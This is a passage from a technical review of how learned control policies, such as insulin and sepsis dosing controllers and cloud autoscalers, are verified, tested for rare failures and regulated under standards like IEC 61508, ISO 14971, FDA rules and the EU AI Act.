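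### Proofs over several steps and repair

The proofs for Pensieve and Canopy cover one decision at a time, so they cannot show that a series of acceptable decisions never leads to a doomed state. A verifier can check longer sequences if it has a model of how the system responds. It passes a set of possible states through the controller, calculates every state that could follow, and repeats the process. This resembles the model checking of sepsis policies, except that the states can vary continuously.

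If the resulting set of states includes an unsafe one, changing only the last action may be too late to prevent it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore search backwards for the latest step at which a different action would have kept the system safe. They change the controller only in the small regions where this is necessary, because retraining the whole network could introduce faults elsewhere. They then verify the controller again.

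One of their controllers steers a simulated car. It had no unsafe runs in 1,000 random trials, but the verifier could not rule out a violation after three steps. The method changed 39 small regions of the controller in 42 seconds, and the repaired version passed verification, giving a proof that the 1,000 successful runs could not provide. Kresse and colleagues note that the trials almost never reached several of these regions. The original controller may have had a rare fault that the trials did not trigger, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

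Kresse and colleagues did not test the method on computing resources. It should suit a single queue, since the next queue length is the current one plus arrivals minus completed requests, but it would still need a limit on arrivals. The method currently works only for systems with few variables, which rules out a cluster where hundreds of services compete for processors.

The same gap exists in mobile networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reports that direct verification of neural network controllers is less developed there than verification of simplified models of their behaviour. It also describes systems in which engineers certify a region of states as safe, and a monitor falls back to a verified conventional controller when the learned policy leaves that region. Only the region and the conventional controller need proofs, so this approach can be used even when the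 learned policy is too large to verify.

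## How many failure-free tests a failure-rate requirement needs

When engineers cannot prove that a controller never fails, they can test whether it fails rarely enough. Passing a short series of tests is weak evidence that it does, because a controller that fails fairly often can pass them all by luck.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given failure rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, the tester can rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate that remains possible is

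p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

None of the 16 patients in the RL-DITR insulin trial had severe hypoglycaemia, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. None of the 75 patients assigned to iNCDSS had it either, and there the rate could be as high as 3.9%. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. If none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest, the risk could still be 3%.

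To show that a policy severely harms at most one patient in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients without a severe event. If one event occurs, it needs about 4,700 patients in total. The policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that severely harms one patient in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of at least one severe event among 3,000 patients.

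For a controller that runs continuously, the sample size is measured in hours instead of patients. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on a single device. A thousand patients could supply those hours in 12.5 days, but their trial would miss any fault that appears only after a device has run for a month.

### The bands in IEC 61508

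IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor. It sorts those functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The table lists the bands as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. It also gives the failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is within each band's upper limit, from Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

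| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
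| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The 34 years of failure-free operation are therefore enough only for the least demanding level, and SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. An insulin controller acts continuously, so the hourly limits apply to it. The per-demand limits are for functions that a system needs only occasionally, which might include a fallback policy that rarely takes over. A patient is not a demand in this sense, so a limit of one severe event in 1,000 patients is not the same as SIL 3.

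*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* adds that the hourly figure is exactly the failure rate used in the zero-failure calculation, but that the standard defines the per-demand figure by the share of time a function is unavailable. That share can differ from the probability of failure per demand if the software is always available but sometimes gives a wrong answer.

The standard does not require developers to demonstrate that software meets these rates. Its demands on software mostly concern how developers build and check it. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability target from the safety function it serves, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown that software meets such a target.

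### Counting earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

Suppose formal proofs and experience with similar systems justify 90% confidence that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 tests. The requirement is 1 in 1,000. The worst case consistent with that belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the controller meets the requirement is

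0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence from earlier evidence reaches 95% after about 830 failure-free tests, compared with 3,000 without prior evidence. If the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence, the assessor would need about 3,300 tests. The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%, which is difficult for a learned policy with no comparable predecessor.

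### A million failures in one outage

A web service that handles 1,000 requests a second completes 3,000 in three seconds. Three seconds without a failure cannot show that fewer than one request in 1,000 will fail over a year, because requests that arrive together share the same servers, traffic and controller. Likewise, if one outage causes a million requests to fail, the operator has observed one event, however much of the error budget it uses.

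Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such clustering. Let p be the overall failure rate and c the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean tests is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

When c equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the formula's results for 3,000 tests of a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

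| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average run of failures | Chance of 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 10 | 74% |
| 99% | 100 | 97% |

If failures come in runs of ten, runs begin a tenth as often as separate failures would, so the tester needs about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000. In the extreme case, where all tests have the same outcome, a system with a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them.

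Salako and Zhao also calculated how confident an assessor should be if they think there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. Under the worst assumptions consistent with that doubt, confidence rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero. A very long failure-free record starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or too alike, or that nobody was detecting the failures. An assessor can avoid this worst case by ruling out those explanations.

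In medicine, decisions about the same patient are related. The 760 iNCDSS recommendations came from 75 patients, so the number of patients is a safer basis for the zero-failure formula than the number of recommendations, which would give an upper limit of 0.4% per recommendation. Even patients are not fully independent, because those on the same ward share doctors and routines.

### New conditions and new versions

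The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. The mode never appears in the operating records, but a new user's data might occasionally contain the combination of inputs that switches it on. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors turned on a jammer.

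A change in the mix of patients can have the same effect. If 3,000 patients are treated without a severe event but only 30 of them have kidney failure, the limit is 0.1% overall but 9.5% for patients with kidney failure. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence of safety for a hospital that treats mostly such patients.

Retraining raises a harder problem because changed software counts as a new item. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that frequent updates to self-driving cars could make the necessary testing infeasible, since the evidence has to come from the same version. If an operator retrained a controller every day, collecting 300,000 hours on each version would require 12,500 devices running for the full 24 hours.

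Developers can reuse some evidence from an old version if they show that the new version behaves like it. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) compares versions of an insulin algorithm by replaying data from real patients. The replay assumes that insulin has a linear effect, and it cannot reliably predict responses such as the body's release of glucose during severe hypoglycaemia, so it is most useful when the two versions give similar doses.

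### Harms that nobody records

When some failures go unrecorded, a clean record supports only a weaker limit on the failure rate. If staff record a fraction f of severe events, the hospital sees a rate of f × p, and the limit becomes about 3/(f × n). To support a limit of one in 1,000, the hospital needs 6,000 patients instead of 3,000 if staff record half of the events, and 30,000 if they record a tenth. Voluntary incident reports in hospitals capture only a small share of problems, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that no failures occurred. Hypoglycaemia at night can also go unnoticed unless the patient wears a sensor.

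Records can also omit the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can intervene needlessly or miss a danger. They asked how many further successes would restore 95% confidence after one failure. A cautious calculation gave a finite number when the log omitted the type of failure. With the type recorded, the same prior beliefs could imply that no number of successes was enough, because a sceptic could believe that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way.

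That extreme result disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. But it shows that even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic when the records are coarse. An insulin log that combines overdoses and missed doses as "dosing errors" has the same weakness.

### Finding rare failures sooner

Testers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose an operator sees ten traffic surges a year and wants at most one in 100 to cause an outage. Waiting for 300 surges without an outage would take 30 years. If each surge lasts five minutes, the operator can run 300 artificial surges on a test cluster in 25 hours, but the result applies only to surges like those.

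Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how much a targeted search for failures can reduce testing. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand, and the typical finished policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than they had used for training.

They solved this by training a neural network on falls by earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. The network predicted which starting positions were dangerous, and the researchers tested the finished policy on the positions with the highest predicted risk. The typical search then took 33 episodes. This works only if the finished policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors, so the search could miss a new kind of fault introduced late in training.

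A search like this finds failures but does not measure how common they are. Rare-event simulation does both, using the same importance weights as off-policy evaluation. Suppose a patient takes insulin and then misses dinner on one night in 1,000. The controller causes severe hypoglycaemia on one in ten of those nights and never on any others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000 nights, so 1,000 randomly simulated nights have a 90% chance of containing no failure.

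The tester instead simulates 1,000 nights and makes the patient miss dinner on half of them, which produces about 50 failures. Missed dinners are 500 times as common in the test as in life, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002:

estimated rate = 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This recovers the true rate of one in 10,000. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies the approach to the evening meal and the night that follows, shifting the sampling step by step towards conditions that cause hypoglycaemia. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 when episodes were sampled at random.

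The weights cannot correct for a danger the tester never samples. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a problem with three separate failure regions, where a method that missed one gave a biased failure probability. A common safeguard is to draw some tests from ordinary conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture to calculate an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence.

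The benefit depended on how well the map of the dangerous region covered the failures. In a test with a simulated drone, the map missed some. After a million simulations, the upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, hardly better than the 1.43% from random sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%. Random sampling works well when failures are that common, so the test is weak evidence about much rarer failures.

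### What a simulated failure rate depends on

In the insulin example, the estimate assumes that patients miss dinner one night in 1,000. If they actually miss it one night in 100, the true failure rate is one in 1,000, ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

Stress tests do not give a failure rate unless the results are weighted by how often each tested condition occurs in use. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) describes 882 simulations with deliberate faults, such as false glucose readings. Adverse events occurred in 33.9% of runs on one simulator and 39.3% on another. Every run contained a fault, so a developer would need to know how often each fault happens in daily life to estimate patients' risk from these figures.

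*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) compares learned insulin controllers in stress tests where patients regularly take too much insulin for meals, eat at irregular times, or lie on the sensor and cause false low readings. Such a list may be incomplete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) reports that controllers with good average results could still fail catastrophically in ways its main evaluation had missed.

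The simulator's model of physiology matters as much as the assumed conditions. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) warns that a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator can overfit to it, so developers should at least estimate the failure rate in a different simulator.

Checking a very low simulated rate against real patients also requires many failure-free tests. If severe hypoglycaemia occurs on one night in 10,000 in simulation, then 3,000 nights without an episode in real patients are compatible with that rate, but also with one nearly ten times as high. Confirming the simulated rate directly would take about 30,000 independent nights without an episode, under the same conditions and with the same version of the controller.

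## What safety standards ask for and what current validation supplies

Medical regulators rarely set a maximum failure rate like those in IEC 61508. They expect a manufacturer to find the hazards, control them, test the product with its intended users and keep monitoring it after release. Most computing services have only contracts to meet. A developer in either setting has to first establish whether a safety standard applies to the policy.

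### When decision support is a medical device

In the United States, this depends on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. The agency revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the law is. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

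1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic instruments, or patterns such as repeated readings from a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

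A sepsis dosing policy like the AI Clinician would probably fail at least three of these. It analyses repeated vital signs, and the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern even when they come from the patient's record. It recommends one combination of doses, which the agency would probably regard as a treatment directive. It also supports urgent decisions, and the agency thinks clinicians making them are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. By contrast, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids can avoid device status.

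Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The AI Clinician would not qualify, because experts still disagree about sepsis doses.

Software that advises hospital doctors on insulin doses is harder to classify. The FDA classifies the insulin dose calculator in its example as a device partly because patients use it themselves. RL-DITR and iNCDSS advise doctors, who can review a dose on their morning round. However, both systems would probably count as devices too, because they recommend a specific dose when slightly higher or lower ones might also be reasonable.

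Urgency used to count against software under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that it now matters only under the fourth. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which is the danger when a sepsis policy abstains. Cooley calls the FDA's position controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the guidance cites only one paper on automation bias, from 2004. The test in the mock intensive care ward doesn't settle the dispute, because doctors there were not under the time pressure that worries the FDA.

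The fourth criterion is difficult for any learned policy to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results that also identifies any missing patient information. In one of its examples, software that ranks depression treatments is a device because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. A reinforcement learning policy bases its recommendation on an estimated return, which a doctor cannot check at the bedside.

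*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a related dilemma. Doctors who take the time to form their own opinion gain little from the software, but those who accept its advice blindly lose control over the treatment. The exemption therefore suits software whose advice a doctor can quickly compare with a guideline, which is rarely possible for a policy meant to improve on the guidelines.

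### Risk management and the software lifecycle

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable, then identifies hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It estimates each risk, adds controls to reduce those that are too high, and checks that the controls work. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefit, and keeps collecting information after release.

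The standard also ranks the types of risk control. A manufacturer should design a hazard out if possible, then consider protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training last. For a dosing policy, this order favours removing a dangerous dose from the available options over displaying a warning beside it. The standard does not set a maximum risk, so two manufacturers could choose different limits for the same hazard and both comply.

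IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains medical software. It has three safety classes, based on the worst harm the software could contribute to after accounting for risk controls outside the software. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk, class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and class C software could contribute to a serious injury or death. A sepsis dosing policy would be in class C unless something outside the software reliably prevented such harm. For class C, the manufacturer must document the requirements and detailed design, test the software in parts and as a whole, control versions, and investigate reported problems.

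The manufacturer chooses the software's safety class by assuming that the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of failure. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to prove a very low failure rate. The amount of work required depends on how bad a failure could be, even if the software has a long failure-free record.

The design and testing steps in IEC 62304 suit a learned policy poorly because they are meant for software in which programmers decide what each part does. The program that runs a neural network may pass every test even though the network's learned parameters, which nobody designed directly, produce dangerous behaviour. The standard also leaves validation of the finished device to other rules. A policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients could therefore comply with it.

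### The FDA's demands on an insulin controller

In January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Rules for particular types of device show more concretely what evidence the agency expects.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump. It followed a 2019 request from Tandem Diabetes Care, the maker of a system called Control-IQ. The FDA put such controllers in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, provided that they meet a list of special controls. These include:

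- **Clinical data** from the intended patients in realistic conditions, with separate data for each type of insulin unless the manufacturer can justify leaving them out.
- **A human factors study** that shows the intended users can operate the controller safely.
- **A traceability analysis** that links the hazards to their controls and shows that every control works in the final design.
- **Tests of lost connections** that show treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump disconnects and when it reconnects.
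- **A log** of the controller's commands, confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and connection failures.
- **Data collection after release**, if the FDA considers it necessary, to confirm safe use and look for rare harm.

A learned controller that has performed well only in simulation would meet few of these demands, even if its developers used the UVA/Padova simulator. The controller must also keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, where a neural network may behave unpredictably. The device's label must advise against use by children unless the manufacturer can show that they can use it safely.

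The required log could also help researchers. Averaging can reverse the order of events, but a record of each command and the pump's confirmation would preserve it.

The rule requires the label to report how often severe hypoglycaemia occurred in the clinical study, but it sets no maximum rate. The FDA decides whether the controller's performance is appropriate. A later manufacturer can usually reach the market by showing that its controller is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the new controller uses different technology, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the existing one and raises no different questions of safety. That might be harder to show for a policy that learned its own dosing strategy than for AIDANET, whose neural network closely reproduces the doses of a conventional algorithm.

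### Planned updates

A dosing policy may need retraining when patients, treatments or sensors change. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

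For example, a plan for an insulin policy might allow retraining every three months on data from new patients, as long as the inputs and maximum dose stay the same. The protocol could reject any version that increases time with glucose below 54 mg/dL in a fixed set of simulations. Extending the policy to a new group of patients would normally need a separate review.

The plan prevents the manufacturer from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results, but it does not provide evidence about rare harm. To provide that evidence, the manufacturer still has to show that each new version behaves much like one with a good clinical record.

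Small changes can also add up. If each version may recommend doses up to 10% higher than the last, doses could be 46% higher after four updates (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). The protocol should therefore compare every version with the one patients used in the clinical study, as well as its immediate predecessor. A policy that learns continuously would need automatic tests before each change takes effect.

### Monitoring after release

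Device manufacturers must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that their products may have caused. These reports depend on someone noticing the harm and suspecting the device. If a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing program come from different companies, each company may assume that another is to blame. The insulin rule therefore requires a plan for who handles complaints, investigations and reports of harm.

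When a controller advises clinicians, a useful record would include the dose it recommended, the dose given, any reason for the difference, and the patient's outcome. Without the recommended dose, investigators could not distinguish bad advice from a clinician's mistake.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that a safety case written before release cannot remain sufficient, because the software changes the clinical practice it was designed for. It calls for assurance throughout use. Changes in practice can also make later validation harder. If doctors adopt nearly 99% of recommendations, as they did in the iNCDSS trial, the new records will contain few examples of any other dose. Even if monitoring produces more data, those records will then provide less evidence for evaluating a replacement policy.

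### The EU's rules and the date for medical devices

In the European Union, medical software has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 and set two dates:

| Date | High-risk systems covered | Relevant example |
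|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | A safety component in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Products covered by the laws in Annex I | A medical device that recommends drug doses |

The 2028 date therefore applies to medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives August 2027 as the original date for this group. The duties apply when the AI is itself a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. Dosing software usually needs this assessment because EU law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, where an outside body checks compliance.

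A system already on the market in August 2028 will be subject to the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A manufacturer could therefore have a reason to release a dosing policy before the deadline and change it as little as possible afterward.

The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes changes planned in the first conformity assessment, an approach similar to the FDA's change control plans. It is less clear when routine retraining would count as a significant design change to a system released before the deadline.

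Medical device developers can plan for 2028, but their exact duties could still change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because other product laws already give at least equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless a later act applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

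The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Like the FDA's insulin rule, it sets no general limit on failures, so the provider still has to justify the declared level.

### Service contracts and safety functions

Service-level agreements are contracts between computing providers and their customers. A provider might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, with a partial refund if it isn't. These agreements can help customers compare providers, but they are not safety cases, because the refund usually depends on how long the service was down, not on what happened to the people who needed it.

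IEC 61508 applies to a computing function when people rely on it to bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. It would cover a program that disconnects overheating batteries in a data centre, but not one that adds processors to a hotel-booking service. If a learned controller manages the cooling and a separate system disconnects the batteries, engineers can treat only the disconnection as the safety function. They still have to estimate how often bad cooling decisions would trigger it.

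The standard's 2010 edition limits the reliability engineers can claim for the cooling controller. For an ordinary control system outside the safety function, they cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Even a million failure-free hours would not allow them to claim a lower rate unless they developed the controller as a safety system. This encourages them to put the protection in a simple, separate component, much like the fallback policies for learned schedulers.

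IEC 61508 does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 family of standards. The failure-rate bands in IEC 61508 are therefore a useful comparison for an insulin controller but not a regulatory target.

### What the newer AI documents add

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little help with learned policies. At all but the lowest safety level, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

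| Use of AI | Example with a learned policy |
|---|---|
| AI carries out part of the safety function | A neural network decides when to disconnect overheating batteries |
| Conventional technology protects a system controlled by AI | A fixed temperature limit disconnects the batteries if the learned cooling controller fails |
| AI helps engineers develop a safety function | A neural network searches for conditions in which the disconnection would fail |

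The fixed temperature limit is the easiest of these to justify, because engineers can test it without understanding the learned policy. It works only if the temperature reading is correct and the disconnection comes early enough. If engineers put a neural network in the safety function itself, they would need evidence about every condition in which the batteries might overheat.

TR 5469 describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of the series as guidance for the same three uses. The third part will contain examples, and the comment period on its draft closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. These documents give engineers a common way to describe the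 role of AI in a system, but engineers still need to show that a particular policy is safe in that role.

### When a hospital or a power grid depends on the cloud

Whether a cloud service is hazardous depends on how the customer uses it. Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps receive dosing commands from a service with a monthly availability target of 99.9%, and a pump can safely run for ten minutes without a new command. A single 43-minute outage would meet the target but leave patients without safe control for 33 minutes. The hospital therefore needs a limit on the length of each outage, which a monthly percentage does not provide.

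A cloud-controlled pump also needs protection at the bedside. Suppose the cloud service has one long outage a month, and each pump has a local fallback that holds a safe dose and alerts a nurse. If the fallback fails in one outage in 1,000, each pump would have a dangerous interruption about once in 1,000 months, or 83 years. This estimate holds only if the fallback and the cloud service fail independently. They could fail together if the fallback had to fetch its settings from that service.

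The hospital's hazard analysis would also have to include the autoscaler. A major accident could bring in many patients and increase traffic to the dosing service. An autoscaler that performs well on ordinary traffic could then fail when the hospital most needs it. The FDA's insulin rule addresses part of this problem by requiring specifications for whatever device hosts the dosing software, as well as tests of lost connections.

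The AI Act's earlier date may apply to power grids. Annex III includes safety components used to manage electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. The European Union explains that software intended only for performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function, which would seem to exclude most autoscalers. But the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so an autoscaler for a grid's control room might qualify even if its only purpose is to use fewer processors.

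The supplier's stated purpose for its software is likely to matter. A cloud company that sells a general-purpose autoscaler may not know that a customer uses it to run a grid, but it would find it much harder to argue that safety was irrelevant if it marketed the same software to grid operators.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and serious harm to health, even when the AI contributes only indirectly. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts in its own right only if it is serious and irreversible. A temporary power cut might therefore not count as an infrastructure incident, but it would count if a patient died because of it. A grid operator that recorded only how long outages lasted could miss such a death.

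### The demands compared with typical studies

The table compares the main requirements from several safety standards with the evidence that studies of learned policies usually provide. Not every requirement applies to every system.

| Demand | Typical medical studies | Typical computing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis: find the hazards and show how the design controls each one | Usually none. The AI Clinician's four dosing hazards are an exception | A limit on response time, but seldom an analysis of who could be harmed |
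| Evidence for intended use: test the system with representative users and conditions | Mostly estimates from past records. Only three of 50 offline studies included a prospective trial | Mostly simulators and small clusters. Puffer's randomised test with real viewers is an exception |
| Failure rate: estimate how often dangerous failures occur | Counts of severe events in small trials, with upper limits of several per cent | Counts of missed targets, often without allowing for failures that occur together |
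| Human factors: show that people can use and oversee the system safely | Rare, apart from a few studies of how doctors respond to advice | Little or no testing of how operators respond when a controller fails |
| Change control: plan updates and test each new version | Usually one fixed version, with no plan for updates | Often measures of how retraining restores performance, but rarely a new safety assessment |
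| Monitoring: detect harm and changes after release | Usually none, because the policy never enters routine use | Detailed performance measurements and sometimes automatic fallback, but little information about harm to users |

The gaps differ because each field measures what is easiest to observe. A computing engineer can record every response time and stop a bad controller within seconds, but may not know that a delayed request came from a hospital. Medical researchers can identify harms that matter to patients, but can rarely test a policy often enough to estimate how common those harms would be.

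More studies of the usual kind would not fill every gap. Another estimate from past records would not show whether nurses can operate a pump, and another month of response times would not show which customers depend on the service. Some of the missing evidence is fairly cheap to collect. A hospital can analyse hazards before training begins, and a cloud operator can ask customers what would happen during an outage. Large clinical trials are much more expensive, so it makes sense to find obvious hazards first. Festor and colleagues describe their own safety analysis of the AI Clinician as necessary but not sufficient.

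### Absolute limits or improvement on current practice

Even with complete evidence, a hospital needs a standard for judging it. The standard can be an absolute limit, such as at most one severe event in 1,000 patients, or it can require only that a policy be safer than current practice. A policy can pass one standard and fail the other. The retrained AI Clinician did better than clinicians on the number of unsafe recommendations, but it would fail any strict limit on untreated low blood pressure.

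The argument for comparing a policy with clinicians is that patients will be treated whether or not the hospital uses the policy. If clinicians cause two severe events per 1,000 patients and the policy would cause 1.5, rejecting the policy for exceeding a limit of one would leave patients worse off. Clinicians also get tired and distracted. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that they sometimes leave a treatment unchanged as the patient's condition changes, though this is not always harmful.

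Absolute limits can also be hard to justify. Festor and colleagues point out that there is no clear threshold for dangerously low blood pressure and no expert consensus on how to treat sepsis. Some limits would also be impossible for any policy to meet, including the best one. A strict limit on reaching low blood pressure would have this problem in the ICU-Sepsis simulator.

Supporters of absolute limits reply that current practice may be a poor or badly measured baseline. Some clinicians' decisions counted as unsafe in the AI Clinician study may have been sound, and learned autoscalers can look good merely because they are compared with a weak rule.

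An average improvement can also hide new harms. Suppose a policy prevents ten deaths among patients with common conditions but causes five among those with a rare one. It saves five lives overall, but patients with the rare condition would have been safer without it. A faulty policy can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients. Hospitals could reduce this problem by setting limits on harm for important groups as well as for the average.

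Safety can decline gradually if each new system is compared only with the one before it. The iNCDSS trial allowed the software to be up to 6 percentage points worse than doctors on time in range. If the same margin applied to two more systems, each compared with its predecessor, the third system could be 18 points worse than the doctors, a loss of more than four hours in range a day. Comparing every new system with the original standard would prevent this, as long as that standard remained relevant.

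The two approaches can work together. A safety case often has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably possible, and EU device law similarly requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Under these rules, doing better than clinicians is not enough if a simple change would remove much of the remaining danger. The retrained AI Clinician would probably fail this test, because its developers could make the software alert a doctor whenever it recommends no treatment for very low blood pressure.

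Someone still has to decide what is reasonable, because more alerts could distract doctors and a larger trial could delay a life-saving treatment. *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls for agreement, before a system enters use, on how much uncertainty and loss of human control is acceptable in each setting. ISO 14971 leaves the limits to the manufacturer and the FDA's insulin rule leaves them to the agency's judgement, so neither gives a hospital a numerical limit for a sepsis policy.
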